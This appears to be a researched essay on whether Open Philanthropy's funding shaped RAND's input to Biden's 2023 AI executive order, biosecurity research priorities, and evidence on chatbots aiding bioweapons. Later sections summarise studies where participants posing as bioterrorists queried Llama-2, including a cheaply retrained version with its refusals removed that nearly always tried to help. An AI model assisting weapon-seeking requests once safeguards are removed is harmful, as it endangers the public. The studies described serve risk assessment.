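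Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who opposed the order, later cited the article in a Senate Commerce Committee (2024) letter to Jason Matheny, RAND's president. Cruz wrote that Matheny had openly admitted, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped the White House draft it. Matheny most likely said this at the recorded meeting. His statement is good evidence that RAND took part, because an executive talking to his own staff would hardly invent a role in a presidential order, though he might exaggerate his organisation's importance.

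Cruz also repeated Bordelon's report that RAND information scientist Jeff Alstott and some of his colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on Section 4, which deals with safety and security. RAND's spokesperson described a smaller role, saying RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

Cruz thought the spokesperson was playing down RAND's part. Liberty Nation, a conservative site, quoted an AI researcher whom Bordelon did not name as saying that RAND would have been a "technical assistance operation" if it had only helped the administration carry out its own priorities. By recommending key provisions in the first place, the researcher said, it had become an "influence operation". The distinction is useful, but by this standard most think tanks in Washington are influence operations, since they exist to recommend policies.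 An outsider also cannot judge how much the researcher knew.

RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said that RAND researched critical topics and then shared its expertise with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). Sella Nevo, who ran RAND's centre for biological threats and emerging technology, complained to VentureBeat that the article had a "conspiratorial tone". He said that advising policymakers "is literally what we do". He also said that neither he nor his centre had known about the order or been directly involved in it, though he thought their work might have indirectly influenced parts of it.

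In September 2025, a RAND spokesperson said in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump’s AI agenda* that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that RAND's researchers had supplied expertise and analysis because policymakers asked for them. This is compatible with what Matheny reportedly told his staff, since he could describe RAND's help without having drafted anything himself. But it does not settle the unnamed researcher's point, because it leaves open whether officials asked RAND how to write rules they already wanted or which rules to adopt.

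Later retellings gave RAND a larger role. DailyAI wrote that RAND's work included "drafting the final documents", and The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* called the order "heavily shaped" by RAND. The claim that RAND sent drafts to the White House is weaker than either, because officials could have rewritten or discarded the drafts.

### What Section 4 required

Section 4 covers AI biorisk, but also cybersecurity, labels for AI-generated media, models that anyone can download, and a future national security memorandum. Linking RAND's drafts to Section 4 therefore doesn't establish which of these topics they covered. Liberty Nation's summary of Bordelon's article connects RAND more specifically with the reporting requirements.

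The Federal Register printed the full order, including those requirements, as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output. They also perform well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The definition's first example is a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

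A company could not escape the order's definition by adding safeguards. In notes on the order, Paul Scharre of CNAS (2023) explained that a user can easily train away a model's refusals to help with dangerous tasks. Training such a model can cost tens of millions of dollars, he wrote, but modifying it may cost only a few hundred.

Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held a model's weights (the stored parameters needed to run it), and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Until federal guidance on testing was ready, a company had to report on whether its model lowered the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors only if it had tested for this.

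The duty applied at first to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, several times more than any existing system had used. The law firm Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) noted that the rules might not affect most AI systems, but that agencies could widen them later by changing the technical conditions.

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genes or proteins, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold. The order had a separate reporting rule for computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would need more than eleven days to reach the general threshold and about 17 minutes to reach the biological one.

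The order does not explain why the threshold is lower for biological models. It is probably because they are much smaller than chatbots, so the general threshold would have missed them. But the lower threshold fits badly with the definition of a dual-use foundation model, since a model trained only on protein sequences is not obviously trained on "broad data" or useful in many contexts. The mismatch may exist because different people wrote the two passages.

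The order also dealt with biological weapons directly. It gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess how people might misuse AI to develop or produce weapons of mass destruction, and required it to recommend ways to regulate the models involved. The Pentagon had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. One topic was whether training AI on government pathogen data could threaten national security.

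Other clauses concerned companies that make DNA to order. A biologist can send such a company a genetic sequence and receive the molecule by post, so a malicious customer might try to buy parts of a dangerous virus. Screening means checking both the sequence and the buyer. Biden told the White House science office to write a framework that would "encourage" companies to screen. Agencies that fund life-science research then had to make their grantees buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. This requirement mattered more than the framework itself because it gave suppliers a commercial reason to comply without a new law.

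### Alstott's licensing proposal

Alstott had wanted something much stricter. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that on 19 April 2023 he emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. He attached a detailed plan for Congress to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI by requiring licences, and wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties.

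Alstott told the recipients that the plan was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep the document and his name off the public internet. Hiday confirmed the email's contents and explained that the document "was not yet final".

Researchers often circulate unfinished drafts in private, and the disclaimer was honest. But 40 congressional staff is a large audience for an unfinished legislative proposal, and they would have known where Alstott worked. He could use RAND's reputation to get a hearing without RAND having to defend the plan as its own. Critics of licensing had never seen the document, so they could not respond to it. This is better evidence for the proxy charge than the grant figures, because it concerns what an adviser did.

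It shows little about the effect of the money, though. Open Philanthropy made its first 2023 gift to RAND in the same month, and Bordelon put the two events in one sentence. But the proposal was detailed and some 40 people had received it by 19 April, so work on it probably began before the gift arrived. Matheny had also been speaking publicly about AI risk by then. On 8 March Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, told a Senate committee that AI was advancing faster than government policy and that private companies had much of the expertise needed to assess it. He later recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post.

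### The Senate hearing

Alstott made his case publicly before the Senate subcommittee on emerging threats on 19 September 2023. In his written statement, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), he wrote that existing AI models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics". He expected that, without safeguards, a lone attacker would eventually be able to cause a pandemic that killed millions.

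Alstott was more cautious when answering questions than in his written statement. When Senator Maggie Hassan, who chaired the hearing, asked about the risk, he said that researchers were still working out how large it was. RAND's own experiment, which compared teams planning an attack with and without AI, was unfinished. Both statements can be true, because a model might assist an attacker without making much difference. But a senator who read only the written statement would have seen only the more alarming one.

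Alstott stated in a footnote that the opinions were his own and not those of RAND or its sponsors. A second footnote described RAND's quality checks and its policy of disclosing who pays for published research, but stated that testimony is not a research publication. Alstott did not mention Open Philanthropy.

Bordelon wrote that the message had "landed with its intended audience", and quoted Senator Mitt Romney's remark about the fright in his soul. The transcript, in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advanced Technology* (2023), weakens that evidence of Alstott's influence. Romney was talking about the whole hearing, which had also covered drones and forged media. He had placed himself "in the camp of being more terrified about AI" before any witness spoke, so Alstott's testimony did not convert him. He had also already listed proposals he had heard elsewhere,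 including testing models before release and tracking powerful chips. Alstott's April plan may have helped spread those ideas on Capitol Hill.

Romney then told the witnesses that he understood about half of their recommendations, and that "maybe that is an overstatement". He thought it was unrealistic to expect senators to work out the details and draft a bill, and suggested putting one person or agency in charge and letting them hire experts. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, replied that the government was short of specialists in both AI and biosecurity. Anyone who can offer a competent draft has an advantage when officials cannot write the rules themselves.

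The witnesses did not all give the same warning. CSET's Dewey Murdick acknowledged the concern that chatbots could make it easier to create dangerous pathogens, but said that the information barrier was "already extremely low" and that other measures, such as screening DNA orders, were probably more urgent. He did not promote the fear of chatbots, even though Open Philanthropy was CSET's main funder.

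### How much of Alstott's advice reached the order

Alstott ended his statement with six recommendations. Cruz later wrote that the order "captures all six", but a comparison with Section 4 does not support his claim.

| Alstott's recommendation, September 2023 | What Section 4 did, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Make owners of large computing clusters report them, secure them and check the identity of anyone running very large computations | Owners had to report clusters. Identity checks were planned only for foreign customers of American cloud companies. |
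| Make developers protect models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations from theft | Developers above the same threshold had to report how they protected their models. |
| Have independent assessors review these models, and hold back any that are unsafe | Developers had to report red-team results. Nobody gained the power to hold a model back. |
| Create a legal safe harbour for sharing safety problems | No equivalent |
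| Make sellers of DNA synthesis services and machines check who their customers are | Officials would write standards for checking customers, which federally funded researchers' suppliers had to follow. |
| Require screening of synthetic DNA above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs | Officials would write screening standards, enforced in the same way. The order set no length. |

The order covered the subjects of five recommendations but adopted none of them in full. It also left out licensing, the main aim of Alstott's April plan, although a president probably could not have created a licensing system without Congress. If RAND staff drafted these provisions, either they had already limited their proposals to what an order could do, or officials cut the drafts back.

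The figure of 10²⁶ is the most specific match, and it appeared in Alstott's statement six weeks before Biden signed the order. But Alstott could have suggested the number to the White House, heard it from officials there, or chosen it independently as the next round power of ten above existing models. There is even less evidence of a link for the lower biological threshold and the National Academies study, because Alstott mentioned neither in his testimony.

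The rules on protecting model weights probably did not originate in RAND's report on the subject, which Nevo, Matheny, Alstott and two colleagues wrote with funding from Open Philanthropy and others. When VentureBeat asked about it, Nevo pointed out that the White House had obtained voluntary commitments on weight security from AI companies months before the report appeared.

### What the think tanks said about their donors

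For his October article, Bordelon asked three of the think tanks about their independence. Hiday said RAND had "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes". He also rejected the idea that work on catastrophic risks would distract lawmakers from present harms, saying analysts could discuss both.

Tessa Baker, CSET's spokesperson, acknowledged that Open Philanthropy was the centre's largest donor but said CSET kept "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations. She noted that some of its researchers also emphasised the harms AI was already doing. Alexa Whaley of CNAS said her organisation took no institutional positions on policy and accepted money from many sources as long as the purpose suited its mission.

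Baker's answer is the broadest, because a donor can influence which subjects a think tank studies without changing any of its conclusions. Murdick's testimony also gives some reason to believe her. Whaley's answer is the least helpful, because even if CNAS could not take positions, Scharre could, and Open Philanthropy had specifically funded his work.

Hiday's guidelines were a sensible protection against a donor who wanted a particular result, but they did not address gifts that Matheny could spend as he chose. Open Philanthropy did not need to influence RAND's analysis if it trusted his judgement, and Good Ventures recorded that his earlier work had impressed the foundation.

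RAND's staff disagreed about the danger of AI. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity’s Greatest Challenge Yet* described a later panel at which five RAND experts discussed whether AI threatened humanity's future. Alstott and the ethics researcher Benjamin Boudreaux thought it did, two others thought it did not pose an irreversible threat, and one was unsure. This split is decent evidence that RAND imposed no official view on its researchers. It is less reassuring about the order, because Alstott, who said that the thought of bad actors turning AI into a weapon "keeps me up at night", was the one supplying drafts.

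### Advice, agreement and cause

Readers of the December article could easily confuse three claims: that RAND advised the White House, that its advice matched Open Philanthropy's priorities, and that Open Philanthropy caused RAND to give that advice.

RAND's role as an adviser is well documented, because Matheny and RAND's spokespeople acknowledged it. The size of that role is less certain, because the report of "substantial" drafts comes from Bordelon, and without the drafts we can't tell which sentences ended up in the order.

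RAND's reported contributions to the order matched its funder's priorities, but only loosely. Open Philanthropy had programmes on advanced AI and on biosecurity, and the contributions were to the part of the order that dealt with both. But many people outside the foundation's circle wanted similar things. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, yet some of its ideas returned under his administration, which nobody suspects of taking direction from effective altruists. A 2026 Trump order contains tasks similar to those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, although the newer order relies on voluntary oversight.

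There is little evidence that Open Philanthropy caused the advice. Bordelon himself told Schreckinger that the foundation often attached few conditions to its money beyond naming an area to work on. Matheny also held his views years before the 2023 gifts, so the gifts were not needed to persuade him. In a 2017 speech quoted by Fox News, he told an effective altruism forum that government jobs offered "a lot of low-hanging fruit" for effective altruists, and that even fairly junior positions could carry great influence. RAND's spokesperson said that Matheny was interested in encouraging talented young people to enter public service. Critics who care more about the movement's influence than the foundation's money will be more troubled that he already held these views.

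Matheny had also recruited from this circle while in government. He brought in Benjamin Buchanan, a senior CSET researcher, to work on AI policy under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, according to documents released under the Freedom of Information Act and reported in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it, so Open Philanthropy was not covering the cost. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Examiner criticized the arrangement but conceded that such ties did not show donors dictating anyone's opinions, because donors often support people who already agree with them.

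Such support can still change what government does by giving people time to write. Whether it did here depends partly on who paid for the time Alstott and his colleagues spent on the drafts. Open Philanthropy's October gift came too late to have paid for much of that work, but its April gift could have. RAND's accounts for the drafting period would show whether it did.

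## Why did some biosecurity researchers object to the money?

Bordelon's articles on Horizon and RAND were mostly about AI policy, and most of the critics he quoted worked on AI or government ethics. His last article of the year, *When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington* (Bordelon, December 2023), also included complaints from people who study disease and biological weapons. They were less concerned with what any adviser had written for the government than with Open Philanthropy's effect on their own field. They thought its money was drawing researchers towards extreme scenarios and away from risks with better evidence behind them.

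### Who spoke to Politico

Bordelon spoke to more than half a dozen sceptical researchers in AI and biosecurity. Only one biosecurity researcher, Nancy Connell of Rutgers University, criticised the foundation's influence under her own name. An anonymous one called the movement's arrival in Washington "an epic infiltration" and feared blowback from funders. An AI and biosecurity researcher feared losing funding. Bordelon also cited two biosecurity researchers who feared retaliation from groups that funded their organisations, and who had seen little or no evidence that AI would significantly raise biosecurity risks. He did not say whether any of these were the same people, so he may have had from two to four anonymous biosecurity sources.

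Their anonymity is some evidence for their complaint, since people who depend on a funder with a lot of power over careers are likely to criticise it only in private. But it doesn't show that their fear was justified, and Bordelon gave no example of anyone losing a grant for speaking out. Readers also can't tell whether a critic had been turned down for money, competed with the grantees, or knew much about AI. At least two of these sceptics still worked for organisations that took the money, so the funding had not driven them out, though it may have kept them from publishing their doubts.

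Bordelon also spent several paragraphs describing effective altruists in Washington. He wrote that they were usually white, typically male and often from privileged backgrounds, and that some shared a group house and had polyamorous relationships. Connell called the movement a "cult" and thought its members tended to go by three initials, as Sam Bankman-Fried did. Almost none of this bears on whether the money distorted research. Race has some relevance, because people who rarely suffer from biased software may consider it a less important problem, and Safiya Noble of the University of California, Los Angeles, told Bordelon that most of AI's near-term harms fall on Black communities. But this point concerns AI and does little to support the complaint about biosecurity.

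### Connell's account and the centre's denial

Connell worked on microbial genetics at Rutgers from 1992 to 2018 and then spent three years as a senior scientist at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Nancy Connell*. In October 2018 she joined the federal board that advises on biological research that could be misused, as the centre announced in *Senior Scholar Nancy Connell appointed to NIH National Science Advisory Board* (2018). She was at Hopkins in September 2019, when Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to the centre.

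She told Bordelon that her superiors there repeatedly pressed staff to put "global catastrophic biological risks" first, at the expense of other subjects. She said the centre emphasised "how issues could be characterized as catastrophic", and did so explicitly to win future grants from Open Philanthropy.

A spokesperson for the centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" Open Philanthropy's first grant, in 2016. The spokesperson wrote that the centre did not direct its work towards existential threats and that the foundation had not paid it to study them. The spokesperson added that the centre had recently held one meeting on AI and biotechnology, without the foundation's money, and that existential risk had not come up.

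The centre's reply contradicts Connell less than it seems to, because she had complained about an emphasis on catastrophic risks and the spokesperson denied that the centre worked on existential ones. *For the Good of the Globe* quotes a definition that the centre's staff published in 2017, in which a global catastrophic biological risk is a "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and the private sector together could not control. Such a disaster could leave most of humanity alive. As Bordelon reported it, the reply did not address whether managers had pressed anyone, or why.

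The denial about existential risk is also hard to reconcile with one of the centre's own publications. *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019) is a study of how to win attention for these risks, and it acknowledges Open Philanthropy's support. A third of it covers communicating about "a catastrophic or existential risk", and its intended readers included philanthropists concerned with existential risk. The centre could fairly answer that this was a study of persuasion, drawing on the history of nuclear winter, bioterrorism and climate change, and that it did not study extinction as such, but that is a much narrower claim than the spokesperson's.

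Some of what Connell described may have followed from the centre's own plans. It had told the foundation in 2017 that it would spend about a third of its money and staff time on catastrophic risks, and a manager asked for such projects in 2018. Open Philanthropy also expected about $1.5 million a year of the grant to buy staff out of projects that the centre thought less important. A researcher whose favourite topic was among those projects could easily have blamed the donor.

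Connell's more serious claim is that managers wanted researchers to present other work as being about catastrophic risks in order to get the next grant. They would have had a motive, because anyone preparing the centre's application could look up its assessor's views. Open Philanthropy lists Andrew Snyder-Beattie as the investigator of the 2019 grant, and he and Millett had argued in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) that reducing the risk of human extinction could be a better use of money than reducing smaller risks.

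The grant agreements would show what the centre had promised, but not what managers told their staff. If managers asked people to relabel ordinary projects, the centre's application for the 2019 grant, earlier drafts of it, and internal emails about which projects to include would probably show it. Bordelon did not cite any of these documents, so Connell's account rests on her word. Her account is first-hand and on the record, which makes it better evidence than the anonymous quotations.

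She left the centre in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so her complaint is about pandemic work rather than AI.

### Berger's reply

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied by email that he thought it was a mistake to treat the foundation's focus on catastrophic risks as "a dismissal of all other research". He wrote that its work on preventing pandemics had once been "derided as speculative", and that when COVID-19 arrived the foundation wished it had done more sooner. He did not think catastrophes that have not happened were safe to ignore just because there is little data on them. He acknowledged "genuine and important expert disagreement" about AI and said the foundation did not want to hide it.

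Berger was right about the pandemic, but it only partly supports his argument. Connell and the other critics accepted that pandemics happen, and the dispute was over how much attention to give to catastrophes far worse than COVID-19. COVID-19 caused around fifteen million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, yet *For the Good of the Globe* treats it as small beside the catastrophes that might come.

His point about data is a good reason to study rare disasters, but also a reason to worry about having one main funder. When data is scarce, a biased field is less likely to run into facts that correct it, and policy depends on the judgement of experts, so it matters more who chose them. Berger's reply, as Bordelon quoted it, did not address the researchers who said they were afraid to disagree.

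### Lentzos's warning

Filippa Lentzos, a social scientist at King's College London who works on biological arms control, had made a similar complaint before COVID-19 and the chatbots. In *Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks?* (2019), she pointed out that biosecurity covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents, reckless research and deliberate attacks. Global catastrophes are among the least likely of these risks, yet Open Philanthropy was spending heavily on them and absorbing much of the field's experienced staff. Investment on that scale, she wrote, "may irreversibly transform the field's collective thinking". She also worried that the foundation had gained power in international biosecurity faster than academics could study its effects.

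Lentzos had no particular quarrel with effective altruism. Two years earlier, in *Ignore Bill Gates* (Lentzos, 2017), she had criticised Gates for warning that terrorists could kill 30 million people with a disease such as smallpox. She argued that few terrorists had ever considered biological weapons and that the technical barriers were higher than people assumed. She thought the real danger came from governments and the groups they sponsor, and that Gates's warnings about terrorists would distract from it. In *Filippa Lentzos on Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, she said that past incidents pointed to crude attacks with casualties in single or double digits. The institute campaigns on existential risk and had close ties to effective altruism, so parts of the movement were evidently willing to listen to her.

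Some effective altruists who responded to the 2019 article did not dispute that a single funder could redirect a field, but argued about whether this was bad. One reply was that Lentzos treated total funding as fixed. Open Philanthropy's money was new, the argument went, so work on catastrophes need not shrink anything else, and she could instead have asked the foundation to fund other biosecurity work as well. This is convincing about money but less so about people, because a donor that doubles a field's budget in a year can't also double the number of people with twenty years' experience of arms control. In the short run, then, Lentzos was probably right that catastrophic risks would take experts away from other subjects, though the problem should ease as grants train newcomers.

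Another reply is that unlikely catastrophes can still matter because of the harm they would do. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's paper multiplies the probability of a disaster by that harm. For instance, a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people amounts to an expected loss of 8,000 lives a year, and far more if future generations count. This is compatible with Lentzos's observation that the worst risks are the least likely. The disagreement is about how much weight to give people who do not yet exist, and whether anyone can estimate such a probability well enough to use it in the calculation. If the true chance were one in a billion, the expected loss among the living would fall to eight lives a year.

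Lentzos also preferred public money because governments answer to voters. In Murray (2023), *Billionaires want to save the world. What's so wrong with that?*, she said that philanthropic funds had "flooded the market" in her small field, and that policy would be "skewed" if experts thought only about pandemics that might kill everyone. She saw a role for private funding and had accepted some. Defenders of philanthropy reply that voters and ministers rarely look beyond the next election, so preparing for rare disasters requires private donors. Both points seem right, because donors who can't be voted out can be patient but are also hard to correct.

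The foundation's spending was also closer to Lentzos's priorities than her article suggests. Open Philanthropy's $1,904,942 grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) was labelled "catastrophic", but it funded work that included strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and reducing threats from states. Lentzos had called for much the same in 2017.

### How one donor can change a field

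A donor can have this kind of influence by affecting which questions get studied, without dictating conclusions. A think tank has more ideas than money, so its staff write up the ones most likely to get funded. Open Philanthropy was open about wanting to change which questions the field studied, citing the lack of work on catastrophic risks as a reason for the 2017 Hopkins grant.

The money probably influenced what Schoch-Spana and colleagues studied, but there is no sign that it influenced what they found. They interviewed 44 experts from 11 countries about what counts as a global catastrophic biological risk and how to persuade others to care about it, a subject few funders would have had much interest in. The findings were hardly what a donor would have asked for. The experts had no shared definition, and some thought the term was a poor way to rally support. The team warned that the term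 could be polarising because it tends to leave out the diseases that poorer countries already have.

The money also affects who works in the field. In *EA Global 2018 Open Philanthropy Project biosecurity update* (2018), a talk at an effective altruism conference, Open Philanthropy's speaker described paying for degrees and internships to help people who were "relatively value aligned with our view on biosecurity". The foundation put a small sum, about $570,000, into the work and studies of five such people, but the field is small enough for five people to matter.

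Senior people also moved between the foundation and its grantees. Jaime Yassif, the programme officer who had recommended Hopkins for funding in 2017, later joined the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) to run the projects in the $1.9 million grant, according to an NTI announcement. Claire Zabel, a colleague of hers at the foundation, had investigated that grant. By 2023 Yassif was a vice president of NTI. Such moves are normal in a specialised field with few employers, but they also mean that grant assessors and applicants have often learned the subject in the same place.

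Some of those who disagree will then keep quiet, even if nobody threatens them. A researcher with ten possible funders can risk annoying one, but when a single foundation pays for most of an institute, a researcher there who annoys it also puts colleagues' salaries at risk. This would explain Bordelon's anonymous sources. Lentzos is a partial counterexample, since she criticised the foundation by name and her career did not obviously suffer. In June 2026 she joined a council that advises the Canadian government, according to King's College London's *King's biosecurity expert appointed to advise Canada on life sciences* (2026). But she works at a university, where a critic probably depends less on any one donor than one at a grant-funded think tank does.

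Finally, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) explicitly aims to persuade governments and funders to give these risks priority, as its *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* explains. A Senate aide who hears the same warning from NTI, from Hopkins and from a fellow down the corridor will naturally count three opinions. If one donor supported all three partly because they already held that view, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected people. It is still some evidence, because each of them had to find the argument convincing.

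One of Bordelon's anonymous researchers said that constant repetition had led Washington to skip the research into whether there is a risk at all. The researcher also thought that frightening talk might impress a policymaker for two meetings, but that the subject would then fade unless someone proposed a practical step. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said that groups funded by the technology industry talked to him about catastrophe, but very few asked him to regulate biased facial recognition.

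The evidence for these effects is uneven. The foundation's own documents show that it wanted to change the questions and recruit people who shared its concerns. The evidence on silence comes from a few anonymous people, and the evidence of an effect on officials is mostly impressions. A fairer test would compare what Hopkins and NTI published before and after their first grants with publications from similar centres without such grants in the same years. That comparison would be difficult after 2020, because COVID-19 changed everyone's research.

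### The case for the grants

Before Open Philanthropy arrived, researchers had already complained that government funding was distorting the field's priorities. The government concentrated heavily on biological threats after the anthrax letters of 2001, and in 2005 The Scientist ran an article headlined "Scientists: too much $$ for bioterror", which Schoch-Spana and colleagues cite. By 2017 official interest had faded, and Open Philanthropy believed that the Hopkins centre's reliance on government contracts was keeping it from the projects it considered most important.

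Governments still spent far more on health security than any foundation. *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Ruhl's guide for donors, argues that governments and traditional philanthropists spend billions on it but neglect the most dangerous threats. Ruhl later went to work for Open Philanthropy, so this is not an outsider's view. If it is right, though, the foundation was correcting an imbalance. Whether the foundation was "dominant" also depends on the comparison. The roughly $70 million it gave Hopkins, NTI and RAND for biosecurity was small beside public budgets and decisive mainly in independent policy research, which had few other funders. Later cuts to federal biodefence have strengthened the argument for having a private funder.

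Much of the money also went to work that few public health officials would find strange. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Open Philanthropy helped pay for the Global Health Security Index, which compared how well countries were prepared for outbreaks, before COVID-19. The foundation also gave $3.5 million to a small Georgetown University centre that studies how countries can prevent, detect and respond to health emergencies. Berger could have emphasised these grants more, because they support his side better than the general point that sceptics had once dismissed pandemics.

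The Hopkins centre had also worked on very large outbreaks long before it had contact with the foundation. Its director, Tom Inglesby, welcomed support for "issues we care so deeply about" and expected a "transformative impact" in the centre's press release, *Open Philanthropy Project Awards $16 Million to Center for Health Security* (2017). Grantees nearly always welcome funding in press releases, but the planned budget gives some support to the idea that the money added work without displacing much. Two-thirds of the expected $8 million a year was for general preparedness. That is about $5.3 million, as much as the centre had previously spent on everything. If the centre kept to that plan, the topics Connell thought her superiors were neglecting should have had at least as much money as before.

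## Did the funder's money shape the findings on AI and bioweapons?

Nancy Connell's complaint about Hopkins concerned pandemic research from before ChatGPT. For the proxy charge to hold for AI, Open Philanthropy's money must also have produced misleading evidence that chatbots help people make biological weapons, and advisers must have taken that evidence to Washington. That claim is easier to check than a complaint about pressure inside an office, because the researchers published their methods and several disclosed who supported them.

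### The experiments of 2023

In *When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington*, Bordelon reported that Deborah Raji was angry about a study by Open Philanthropy-funded researchers, which suggested that models like ChatGPT could greatly speed up the development of bioweapons. Raji thought the evidence was poor and said anyone who looked into it for a minute would see that it was "stuff that you can literally Google and find online".

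Bordelon did not name the study. Two 2023 papers fit his description, both from the group around Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio.

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-hour exercise in an MIT class, in which three groups of three or four people without graduate training in science asked GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four viruses and pointed to published research on them. There was no comparison group, and the students could also use search engines, so nobody can tell how much the chatbots added. Soice and colleagues admitted that the exercise was "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments", but still concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents "widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified".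 They named no funder, but two of the five authors worked at SecureBio, which Open Philanthropy supported.

The second paper, published in October, acknowledges funding from Open Philanthropy. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, asked 17 people to pretend to be bioterrorists and seek help from two versions of Llama-2, a model that Meta lets anyone download. One version had its usual safeguards. Outside developers had retrained the other to answer anything, for about $200. Participants had one to three hours and could search the web. The ordinary version refused nearly every openly malicious request, while the retrained one nearly always tried to help. None of the 17 obtained all the information they wanted, though one came very close.

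The experiment was a reasonable test of whether safeguards survive once a developer publishes a model's weights, and they did not. But it compared one chatbot with another, so it could not measure uplift, which requires a comparison group with only the internet.

The October paper fits Bordelon's wording about funding better, and the June paper fits his mention of ChatGPT. Raji's objection applies equally to both. Gopal and colleagues conceded that the necessary information was already in print and online, since they had used public sources to draw up the checklist for grading participants. They argued that chatbots nonetheless make it much easier to find and understand, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". That is plausible, because many people who would never read forty virology papers will ask a chatbot. But a comparison with an internet-only group would have measured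 how much easier chatbots make it.

Jeff Kaufman, a SecureBio employee, also criticized the paper. He liked several things about it but wrote in *Public Weights?* (2023) that it suffered from "being undecided" about its message.

### "Propaganda or Science"

In November 2023 a pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, published *Propaganda or Science*, a much longer version of Raji's objection, on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI. 1a3orn (2023) examined a policy paper in which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly. 1a3orn followed all the paper's citations about biological risk to see what evidence they ultimately relied on.

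The essay sets two conditions for that evidence. It must show that a chatbot provides knowledge people cannot easily get elsewhere, which is Raji's point, and that lacking this knowledge is a serious obstacle to making a weapon. If materials, equipment and practical skill account for nearly all the difficulty, even a perfect tutor would remove very little of it.

According to 1a3orn, none of the citations met both conditions. Some were background papers on what chatbots could do in chemistry. Others led to statements by AI companies, the strongest of which came from Anthropic. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for more than 150 hours and thought its models might help a bad actor more than the internet alone would. It said the effect was probably small but growing fast, and warned that the risk could become real within two or three years, but it had not published the data.

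Most of the remaining citations led back to the MIT classroom exercise. 1a3orn found that other organisations had cited it for claims it could not support. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk, cited it in a policy document for the claim that chatbots could give step-by-step instructions for making deadly pathogens. The document left out a caveat from Soice and colleagues, who wrote that the students had not had time to ask a chatbot to take them through a protocol.

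1a3orn then traced the money and found that Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, half a million to a think tank behind another cited document, $77,000 to the person who wrote a third, at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety and at least $5 million to GovAI. These sums come to about $11 million, although 1a3orn put the total at "at least tens of millions". Most of the money supported whole organisations and was not payment for particular findings.

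The essay offers two explanations. The foundation may have honestly wanted to know whether chatbots were dangerous but ended up with experiments that could not answer the question, or it may have wanted citations to support a policy it already favoured. 1a3orn thought the truth might lie between the two. The more damaging point is that, apart from Anthropic's unpublished work, nothing in the chain could have led anyone to conclude that open models were safe. Experiments that can support only one conclusion are weak evidence for it, even if everyone involved is sincere.

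### How the funded researchers replied

One of the October paper's authors replied under the essay that the team had discussed a Google comparison before the experiment and decided against it "for various reasons". The author agreed that the comparison would have made the work more rigorous, and that the paper did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. But the author thought future models would, because they would act as cheap expert tutors. The author asked sceptics whether they would bet on chatbots having almost no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years and, if not, why weapons research should be different.

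1a3orn expected chatbots to speed up laboratory work generally, much as spreadsheets do, and thought this would be good overall. This is a fair answer to a claim about ordinary productivity, but it is less convincing if even a small increase in the number of capable attackers could lead to millions of deaths.

Other readers complained that the essay had failed to distinguish present models from future ones. The GovAI paper said in a footnote that it did not claim existing models were already too risky. 1a3orn accepted part of the criticism, but pointed out that the paper also called it prudent to assume the next generation might be dangerous and recommended that governments start acting.

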